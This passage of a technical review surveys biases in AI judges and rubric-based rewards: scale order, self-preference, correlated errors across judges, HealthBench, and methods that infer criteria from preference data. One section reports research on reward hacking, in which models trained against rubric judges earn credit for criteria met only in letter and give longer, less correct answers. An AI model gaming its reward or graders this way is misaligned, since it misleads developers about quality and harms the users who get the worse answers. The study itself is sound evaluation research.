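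The unexplained part could be a hidden criterion or just noise. If it were mostly noise, averaging over hundreds of questions would remove nearly all of it, and the criteria would then explain the final ranking of models almost perfectly, and in fact they explain 99.8% of it. Feuer and colleagues instead take this as a sign that the ranking method hides real uncertainty. Neither interpretation rules out shared bias, because a bias that affects both the criterion scores and the verdict would count as explained variation.

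Low schematic adherence is a reason for developers to compute the reward from the criterion scores instead of using the judge's verdict. For example, conciseness scores were among the most distinct from the scores on other criteria, but they had little effect on the judge's verdicts. A developer who sets the weights could give conciseness as much influence as it should have. Setting weights works less well for separating correctness from style, because their scores are almost interchangeable.

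### The order and numbering of the scores

Other shared errors come from features of the rubric that carry no meaning. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of a rubric's score options affects the scores judges give. Six judges rated texts from four datasets under ten different orders of a five-point scale. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge that responded only to the descriptions would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

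When a judge rated several criteria at once, their order also affected the scores. Reordering the criteria changed which candidate response scored highest for 15% to 41% of prompts. The candidates were probably often close in quality, so small shifts in score could change the winner. These shifts still matter for training, which often depends on small differences between responses to the same prompt.

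Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, kept the descriptions of each score level but reversed their numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. They then converted the reversed scores back and counted how often they matched the originals. Because judges do not always repeat their own scores, the experiment also included a second run with the original numbering. The bias is the extra disagreement:

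$$\text{extra disagreement} = \text{agreement on repeating} - \text{agreement on reversing}.$$

On SummEval, reversal lowered Gemma-4-31B's agreement with its original scores by 16.9 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by only about 4. Gemma gave the same score 97.7% of the time in the repeated run and 80.8% after reversal, compared with 86.2% and 81.9% for GPT-5.4. Without the repeated run, the two models would have looked equally robust to reversal.

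Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks and found extra disagreement in 34 of the 35 combinations, exceeding two percentage points in 30 of them. On SummEval, six of the seven judges were least affected when rating consistency, which they could check against the source article, and most affected when rating coherence or relevance. Having a source to check against may therefore reduce this bias. But safety was among the most affected qualities on another benchmark, even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

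The amount of detail in the instructions can matter too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models judge whether 600 answers were accurate. More detailed prompts made the judges less lenient by 28.9 percentage points, although design choices rarely changed their accuracy. Two judges can be equally accurate when one mostly passes wrong answers and the other mostly fails right ones, but their errors would train a model differently. In a separate task of rating sentences for sentiment and toxicity, changing only the scale moved the measured bias by up to 0.93 points.

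### Judges that rate their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's bias towards its own responses or those of related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether precise yes-or-no criteria prevent it, using criteria that a program can check. They took 541 prompts from IFEval, which have instructions such as "no commas", and 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where each criterion was whether the code passed a particular test. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged one another's.

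The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had actually failed. For each judge, they calculated

$$\frac{\text{share wrongly passed in its own answers}}{\text{average share wrongly passed in unrelated models' answers}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and 1.5 means the judge is 50% more likely to pass its own failures. On LiveCodeBench, six of the twelve judges exceeded 1.5. GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20, but it judged 97% of the tests correctly, so the ratio is probably a small error rate divided by a tiny one. The effect was weaker on IFEval, where eleven judges had ratios above 1 but only two of the differences were statistically significant.

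A model that misunderstood a programming problem when writing its code may misunderstand it in the same way when judging the code, without anything like favouritism. Running the code would fix that, but better definitions of the attributes would not.

Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective, human-written criteria. Self-preference shifted models' scores there by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. Self-preference affected criteria about communication and emergency referrals more than those about accuracy. The true answers were not available, so the comparison relied on a majority vote of five models, which could itself be biased. Five of the twelve judges, however, were less likely to wrongly pass their own answers than those of unrelated models.

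The results offer some support for rubrics. On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges chose between two responses than when they applied criteria to one response at a time. However, judges asked for a single score showed about as little self-preference as those using the rubric, so the benefit may come from showing the judge one response instead of two.

### Scoring one attribute per call

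The obvious remedy for anchoring is to ask about each attribute separately, so that the judge never sees its other scores. Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper judges on the Brazilian essays. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed less halo. The judge still reads the whole essay each time, so the essay's style could affect every score and explain some of the remaining halo. Lower halo doesn't guarantee greater accuracy, since random errors in the scores would lower it too.

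Separate calls can also help with what *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls rubric interference, where the judgement on one criterion changes depending on which others the judge evaluates with it, even though the response stays the same. Using a separate call for each criterion removes both this interference and the effect of criterion order that Xu and colleagues found, but it requires more calls.

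Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces leakage between scores, but other errors persist. A judge that misreads a criterion can misread it just as easily when scoring it alone. When Feuer and colleagues scored the criteria one at a time, the scores changed dramatically but the ranking of models stayed the same. In Pombal's experiment, self-preference became slightly stronger, perhaps because a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to excuse a failure.

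*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, includes division into "mutually independent units" in its definition of a rubric. The experiments suggest testing whether each judge scores the criteria independently, even when the written criteria look distinct.

### Changing the order and direction of the scale

Errors caused by the rubric's layout are easier to remove, because the developer can vary the layout and average the results. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points when the best score is listed first, subtracts 0.2 when it is listed last, and adds 0.3 for a long answer in either order. Averaging the ratings from the two orders cancels the 0.2 but leaves the 0.3.

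Xu and colleagues compared ten balanced orders, ten random orders, and ten repetitions of the standard order. Balanced and random orders worked about equally well. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement from ten. Whether varying the order made scores more accurate depended on the judge. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation with human ratings on SummEval rose by 0.083 compared with repeating the standard order, but the gain was only 0.018 for GPT-OSS-120B, which already had little order bias. Across six judges and two datasets, balanced orders clearly beat repetition in eight of twelve cases.

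Kim and colleagues found that reversing the numbers and averaging the two directions brought scores closer to human ratings than a single run did in 13 of 14 cases. But averaging any two runs can reduce noise, so they also compared averages of two runs with the original numbering, two with the reversed numbering, and one of each. Over 20 combinations of judge and benchmark, the mixture never clearly beat both of the alternatives.

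With Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, mixing the original and reversed numberings was 2.84 percentage points more accurate than two runs with the original numbering, but only 0.19 points more accurate than two with the reversed numbering. Most of the improvement seems to come from the reversed scale working better for this judge. Averaging cancels the two scales' errors only if they are equal and opposite, which isn't guaranteed, but it still makes the reward depend less on an arbitrary choice of direction.

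### Combining several judges

A panel of different models comes closest to providing the disagreement that a single judge lacks. In Pombal's experiment, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced but did not eliminate self-preference on IFEval, and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. This makes sense because only a few judges favour any one family's answers, and the others can outvote them. The quality of the judges mattered more than how many families they came from.

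Panels do much less about errors that the judges have in common. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, $n$ judges whose errors correlate at $\gamma$ are worth only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent raters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges, which makes them worth only 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth about 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51, and shared errors remained after changes to model family, prompt style and training seed.

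The nine judges also shared a directional bias. All of them were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. On about half of those items the wrong answer was "contradiction", although this was the correct label for only 16.5% of the data. No voting rule can recover the right answer when every judge gives a wrong one. Some of the items may be mislabelled, but the strong lean towards one answer suggests that many of the errors are real.

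Sunkavalli's essay scores show the same problem on a numerical scale. Eleven of the twelve judges gave lower scores than the human reference scores, so the average of all twelve would still be about 88 points too low out of 1,000. But the reference scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and may themselves be too generous.

AI judges from different companies are not necessarily independent. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, but mixing families did not reduce the number of judges needed for a reliable result.

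A developer can also assign each attribute to a separate judge and learn how to combine the scores. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, did this with ten judges for qualities such as truthfulness, clarity and conciseness. A learned combination explained about 58% of the variation in overall preferences, compared with 50% for a simple average of the ten scores. It was also more robust than the average when the researchers distorted the judges' scales.

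The learned combination was vulnerable to bias in the preferences used to train it. It tolerated random errors reasonably well, and still explained more than 50% of the variation when they affected 30% of the simulated raters. When half the raters had a systematic bias, it explained less than 40%. This matches the earlier algebra for fitted weights. The raters were language models playing 14 different personas, so the exact percentages may not apply to people.

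### Errors that judges share when they share a rubric

Rao and Callison-Burch ran the most direct test of whether different judges make the same mistakes with the same rubric. They gave the same written criteria to three language models and to Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for the permitted answers instead of text. The judges rated responses from nine human-labelled datasets, including HelpSteer2. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people.

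Part of that gap may come from the human labels. Correctness and helpfulness nearly coincide in the HelpSteer2 labels, so a judge that distinguished between them would disagree with the raters even if its scores were better. Noise in the labels would also lower the judges' agreement with people but not with each other.

Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets and checked how the language models had scored the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of cases, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors had been independent. The figure was 96.8% when the language models scored the whole rubric at once instead of one criterion per call, and 94.8% with more expensive models. Taking the median score of a panel never clearly beat the best single judge. Human raters had also disagreed about most of the items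 that had several raters, so some of the judges' answers may be defensible.

The rubric could cause such errors if it leaves out something that the human raters knew. On a set of essays by English learners, human raters put 36.3% of their scores in the top two of five levels, while Jev and the three language models each put at most 4.2% there. The top level for grammar describes "native-like" writing. Judges that apply this literally would almost never award it, whereas people who have marked many learners' essays may treat it as the best a learner can be expected to do. Every judge given the same rubric could then be too harsh in the same way, and none of the remedies above would change that.

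But the text can't be the whole explanation. A second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, read the same descriptions and matched the human labels on 51.0% of these scores, about as often as one human rater matched the others. The language models matched the labels on between 14% and 30%. Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain the difference. The Decider's training data included many human labels, among them the HelpSteer2 ratings, which may have taught it how people use such scales.

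Correcting judges against a sample of human scores can remove some of this error. With 100 human-scored essays, Sunkavalli corrected each judge's average harshness and reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. More elaborate corrections reduced it only to 154, because much of the disagreement was about particular essays. This method treats the human scores as the standard, so any bias in them is passed on to the judge. A check on one dataset may also be a poor guide to another. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that rubric edits that pass benchmark checks can still shift a judge's preferences on other data.

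Rao and Callison-Burch suggest testing whether the rubric or the models' training caused the error by giving the same criterion texts to untrained people. If those people also almost never awarded the top grammar score, the wording would be the likely cause, and the developer could rewrite it or add example essays for each level. If they scored like the original raters, the error would more likely come from something the models learned in training, and a clearer rubric might not be enough.

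## Finding the qualities that a fixed list leaves out

A fixed list of attributes can't include every quality that matters only for certain prompts. An answer about a baby's fever should tell the parents when to seek emergency care, but raters using HelpSteer's five scales can reflect this only in a general score such as correctness. To fill such gaps, some developers write separate criteria for each prompt, and others infer from existing ratings which qualities people respond to. Both approaches leave the choice of criteria to a new person or process, which may have its own bias.

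### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) consists of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own list of criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese counterpart, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, and a grader, normally GPT-4.1, marks it as met or not met. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. Suppose a conversation's criteria list two desirable qualities, worth 10 and 5 points, and a fault worth −8. A response with the first quality and the fault scores 2 out of 15, or 13%.

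To check the grader, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which uses HealthBench to assess Google's AI Overviews, counts 60,896 physician grades covering 29,511 responses. It compares graders with physicians by macro-F1, which scores a grader separately on "met" and "not met" and averages the two. Simple accuracy would overrate a grader that always answers "met". If physicians mark 80% of criteria as met, that grader is right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44 because it never finds a failure.

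This check shows whether a model applies the shared criteria as physicians would, but not whether the lists are complete. It doesn't cover criteria specific to one conversation, which made up 85% of the criteria in the Google study.

Physicians may also share professional habits, such as advising people to see a doctor. To test how much its results depended on this, the Google study removed every accuracy or completeness criterion that mentioned seeking care. That left 247 of roughly 3,460 answers with no accuracy or completeness criteria. A referral may well have been the most important thing in those conversations, but we can't tell from physicians' agreement whether the advice was sound or they shared a habit of over-referring.

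### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned prompt-specific criteria into a training signal. A language model wrote the criteria for each medical or scientific question, usually with a reference answer to work from. A model judge then marked each criterion $c_j$ as 1 if the response met it and 0 if not, and the reward was

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

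An essential criterion had a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, while avoiding a named pitfall earned 0.9.

One of their example questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The two essential criteria are using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Three important criteria, one optional criterion and one pitfall bring the total weight to 5.3. A response that recommends the wrong dose but satisfies everything else scores 4.3/5.3, or 81%. A short response that gives the right formula and dose and avoids the pitfall, but meets no other criteria, scores 2.9/5.3, or 55%. The wrong answer scores higher even though the list includes the most important quality, the correct dose.

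In a second version, the judge read the whole list and gave the response one score from 1 to 10. This version produced the main result, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, over a model trained on scores from a judge that had no criteria. The single score worked better overall than the weighted sum, but it lost some of the control that separate scores are supposed to provide, because the judge again made the trade-offs itself.

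A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than criteria specific to each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to requirements and common errors that a generic list misses.

They also trained models on HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the judge saw during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and response | 23.9% |
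| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| Criteria a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Criteria written without a reference answer did hardly better than showing the judge a reference answer. Much of a checklist's benefit may therefore come from the expert knowledge that goes into it. With that knowledge, the model wrote criteria that did at least as well as the physicians'. But HealthBench is itself a checklist, so training on checklists could raise the score partly by teaching the model to cover more items. The gain on GPQA was smaller, but it is better evidence of a general improvement.

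The quality of automatically written criteria also depends on the question. One of the published science prompts asks how "immulcifiers" (apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The one-sentence reference answer doesn't mention them, but the model wrote an important criterion requiring the response to explain how immulcifiers work and give an example. A response pointing out that the word doesn't exist could score lower than one that treated it as real, and the same criterion would apply to every response to that prompt.

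### Criteria met only in letter

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often training exploits the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific prompts with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and asked three frontier models whether the response really met them.

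With the weak judge, all three models rejected 39% of the new credits on medical prompts at first and 65% by the end. On science prompts, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science. These figures are conservative, since a credit counted as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

The two judges wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally often. They accepted a response that met only part of a criterion with several requirements, inferred a claim that the response never made, or accepted something on the same topic in place of the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the other, but in similar proportions, so a better judge is a partial remedy.

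Even accurate marking did not ensure better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the stronger judge. Frontier judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the criteria the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the judges without criteria rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

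The content of the lists may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% depended on the absence of errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria that the responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes predicts this pattern.

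AI judges, not patients or doctors, preferred the untrained model. The judges also rated five named qualities, including conciseness, and this may have primed them to penalise long answers, as Hosking's error checklist seems to have primed people. Each configuration also had only one training run.

### Missing criteria or the wrong arithmetic

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal but disputes the cause. It trained the small model Qwen3-4B on medical checklists and then scored it in two ways on HealthBench. "Coverage" used each conversation's own criteria. "Appropriateness" used the physicians' consensus criteria, which had played no part in training and ask, for instance, whether an emergency referral is clear. The results, averaged over three training runs for each reward, were as follows:

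| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When asked about a baby with a fever, the model trained on the weighted sum wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in a long text. OpenAI's newer HealthBench evaluations penalise longer answers, but shortening the answers in this experiment barely helped.

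The paper attributes the problem to adding up the criteria scores, which lets easy criteria make up for a critical one. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase might change it. Grouping the criteria, so that a group earns credit only when all its criteria are met, reduces the value of such additions. If a group has four criteria and the other three each hold half the time, independently, meeting the fourth earns credit only one time in eight.

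Adding up the scores is part of the problem, since changing the arithmetic while keeping the wording helped. But grouping the criteria recovered only about 9 of the 28 points lost, and giving the whole list a single score, which involves no adding up, still left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model. Something else must account for the rest. Missing criteria are a plausible cause, since nothing on the lists forbade burying the decision in unrequested advice. The paper's own method adds a clause to each group naming a fault that cancels the group's credit. Each clause is partly a new criterion as well as a new way of adding up, and removing the clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points.

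Training on checklists also produced gains. In writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points, and two AI judges that were given no rubric preferred the trained model in nearly every pair. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 41.1% to 44.7%. The researchers could not say why the problem did not affect writing. Both this study and Mahmoud's used small models, so the losses may differ in the much larger models that companies deploy.

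Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, combine checklists with inference from data. They too found that some qualities declined as the total rubric score rose. To remedy this, they compare responses on each quality separately and add qualities extracted from overall preferences. This generally led to better responses than using a single reward or simply combining several rewards.

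### Principles that reproduce raters' choices

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of written principles that explains an existing set of preferences. A language model proposes principles that could account for the choices. The method groups similar ones, keeps one from each group, tests them against the data and discards those that fail. The aim is to find a list $c$ of at most $n$ principles that maximises

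$$\text{agreement}(p_o,\ p_M(c)),$$

where $p_o$ are the original choices and $p_M(c)$ are the choices that a language model makes when it follows the list. If "prefer the longer response" reproduced 70 of 100 choices, its agreement would be 70%. A high score would mean that the principle describes the raters well, whether or not it is a good principle.

A short list may miss preferences that matter in only some conversations. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared this method with their own and found that it missed a strong preference against refusals among users of LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbot responses. Refusals appeared in 16% of the pairs. If the response that didn't refuse won about 65% of those, adding a principle about refusals would raise agreement by only two or three percentage points. A search for the best overall fit could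 easily miss such a small gain, even if the preference concerns safety.

Movva and colleagues instead start with the responses and use the votes later. They represent each response as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and subtract one list from the other in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then breaks each difference into a few recurring features, on average 4 out of 32. A language model reads the pairs in which a feature is strongest and describes that feature in words. Finally, a regression on the votes estimates how each feature changes a response's chance of winning, controlling for length.

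On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Across seven datasets, the features achieved 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. At least one of the four active features matched the rater's written explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

The method can reveal only preferences about qualities that vary between responses. If every response in a dataset sounds equally confident, no analysis of the votes will show whether confidence sways people. Raters for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed in style and in whether they engaged with the topic. Community Alignment asked one model for diverse answers, and these differed more in subject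 matter. How the responses are generated therefore helps determine which attributes the method can find. The method is also likely to miss preferences about factual accuracy, because the numerical representations rarely capture accuracy and Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers.

### From a predictive feature to a bias

A developer who has both attribute scores and overall preferences can use such a feature to look for a tilt outside the rubric. Let $\Delta a_k$ be the difference between two responses' scores on attribute $k$, and let $f$ be the difference in the newly found feature. The developer fits

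$$\log\frac{P(\text{first preferred})}{P(\text{second preferred})} = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta a_k + \beta f.$$

If the rubric captures everything that influences the raters, $\beta$ should be close to zero. Suppose $\beta$ is −0.8 for mentioning environmental sustainability. If two responses have identical scores on every attribute and only one mentions sustainability, the one that mentions it will win 31% of the time.

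Leakage and noise can distort $\beta$, just as they distort fitted length weights. To look for leakage, the developer should also check whether the feature predicts each attribute score.

Even a well-measured effect may reflect reasonable judgement by the raters. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Indifference to the environment seems an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked, so the raters were right to mark it down. However, a reward model could learn to penalise the topic everywhere, including in answers about climate policy.

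The researchers took a different view of the LMArena refusals. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, one response properly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. The researchers treated these votes as misaligned and reversed up to 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on the edited data scored 46.2% on the safety section of the benchmark RewardBench 2, up from 8.9%. Guessing would score 25%. The model's accuracy elsewhere barely changed. This shows a developer can find and remove a specific preference. But the users had voted for what they wanted, and the benchmark's authors had decided that refusing was correct, so the higher score can't independently justify overruling the users.

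Other preferences are harder to classify. PRISM's raters disliked responses that declined to give an opinion on controversial topics, but they also disliked responses that gave definite ones. A regression can only measure what these raters wanted, and how neutral an assistant should be is a policy question. Preferences also vary between datasets. Flippant jokes helped responses win on LMArena and in Reddit data but hurt them in HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) similarly found that raters favoured more polite responses in PRISM and in another dataset, MultiPref, but that politeness made almost no difference in general arena data. Verbose responses had an advantage in all three datasets. A developer who calls the preference for verbosity a bias and the preference for politeness legitimate is applying a standard that doesn't come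 from the data.

### Yes-or-no principles from written reasons

Raters' own explanations are another source of criteria. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used them in *RLBFF* to develop "binary flexible feedback". They started from 40,821 pairs of responses in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, where up to three people had written a paragraph about each response. A language model converted each paragraph into principles, each marked yes or no, such as "code readability: no", and had to quote the words that supported each one. When three volunteers checked a sample of 126, their majority verdict agreed with the extracted principle in 88.9% of cases.

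The extraction produced about 1.2 million principles, but the researchers kept a principle only if every other rater of the same response had mentioned something similar. That left about 100,000, or roughly 33,000 after merging the three raters' versions. The filter removes idiosyncratic complaints, but it also favours whatever most people notice. If each rater independently mentions clarity 80% of the time and a subtle factual error 30% of the time, all three mention clarity in 51% of cases and the error in 3%. Filtering therefore takes clarity from less than three times as common as the error to 19 times as common. A fault that most raters overlook because of a shared habit would rarely survive.

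The resulting reward model takes a prompt, a response and a principle, and its score is how much more probable it considers "yes" than "no". Wang and colleagues compared it with an ordinary preference model trained on the same prompts and responses, using the length and formatting test in RM-Bench:

| Reward model | Correct response has the style advantage | Incorrect response has the style advantage |
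|---|---|---|
| Trained on overall preferences | 89.2% | 64.2% |
| Trained on one principle, helpfulness | 85.3% | 72.2% |
| Trained on many principles | 85.5% | 80.5% |

The model trained on many principles was much less sensitive to length and formatting. At test time, the researchers gave it the principle that best suited each category of question, which could have helped. But when they used "accuracy of information" for every category, it still scored 79.6% in the harder condition, so most of the benefit came from training.

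The difference was smaller on PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs in which all three human raters agreed that one response satisfied a stated principle, such as avoiding repetition, and the other did not. The new model chose correctly in 91.6% of pairs, and the preference model, which was not given the principle, did so in 89.5%. In most pairs, then, the response that satisfied the principle was also the one the preference model scored higher overall. The benchmark can't show whether this reflects a halo effect or a real link between the qualities.

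Training Qwen3-32B with the principles also raised its score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 for training on overall preferences. However, the principle-based reward came from a model that reasons before scoring, which takes more compute, so the principles may not account for all of the gain.

### What people say they value and what they reward

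Written reasons can supply criteria only if people know and report what influences them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested a related question in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (October 2026), using the PRISM data. The 1,396 participants first rated how important qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them in AI responses. Each then held about six conversations, in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and rated every response from 1 to 100. The study covers 29,347 responses from 21 models.

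The researchers measured twelve features of each response's text. Seven were meant to match qualities in the survey. The number of cautionary phrases, for example, stood in for safety. The other five, including length, formatting and refusals, had not appeared in the survey. A regression compared responses to the same prompt while controlling for the model that wrote them and their position on the screen. The table shows how many rating points went with an increase of one standard deviation in some of the features:

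| Feature | In the survey? | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes | +3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | Yes | +0.05 |

Length had the strongest association, but the survey hadn't asked about it, so a rubric built from the survey would have omitted it. The median response was only 57 words, so longer ones may simply have been more informative, and this result doesn't establish a bias. The association was also weaker, at 1.84 points, in later turns, where people compared two responses from the same model. But length could still affect ratings on a rubric that left it out, since people perceived longer responses as more factual and informative.

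The researchers tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more. When they measured the qualities by text features, the average effect was only 0.09 points (standard error 0.08), so it could easily be zero. They then measured the qualities by other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the response. For example, people who prioritised creativity might give higher ratings to models that others found creative. The average effect was then 0.93 points, which was clearly different from zero.

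People's stated priorities are therefore informative, but about qualities as readers perceive them. The text features were crude, which could explain much of the weak result. For instance, counts of numbers and capitalised words are a poor measure of whether a response is factual. The other participants' opinions had a different weakness, because models that scored well on one quality tended to score well on all of them. After the researchers adjusted for this general reputation, an effect of 0.29 points remained, so people were responding to more than overall quality.

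Some participants had asked in their comments for shorter or longer answers, and these requests predicted how much they rewarded length, although their priorities among the survey's broad qualities did not. For each standard deviation by which a person's requests in other conversations leaned towards shorter answers, the reward for length fell by 0.78 points, or about 14% of the average effect. This estimate is rough because the software that identified the requests missed about four fifths of them. It still suggests that developers who survey users before writing a rubric should ask about visible features, such as answer length, as well as broad virtues such as helpfulness.
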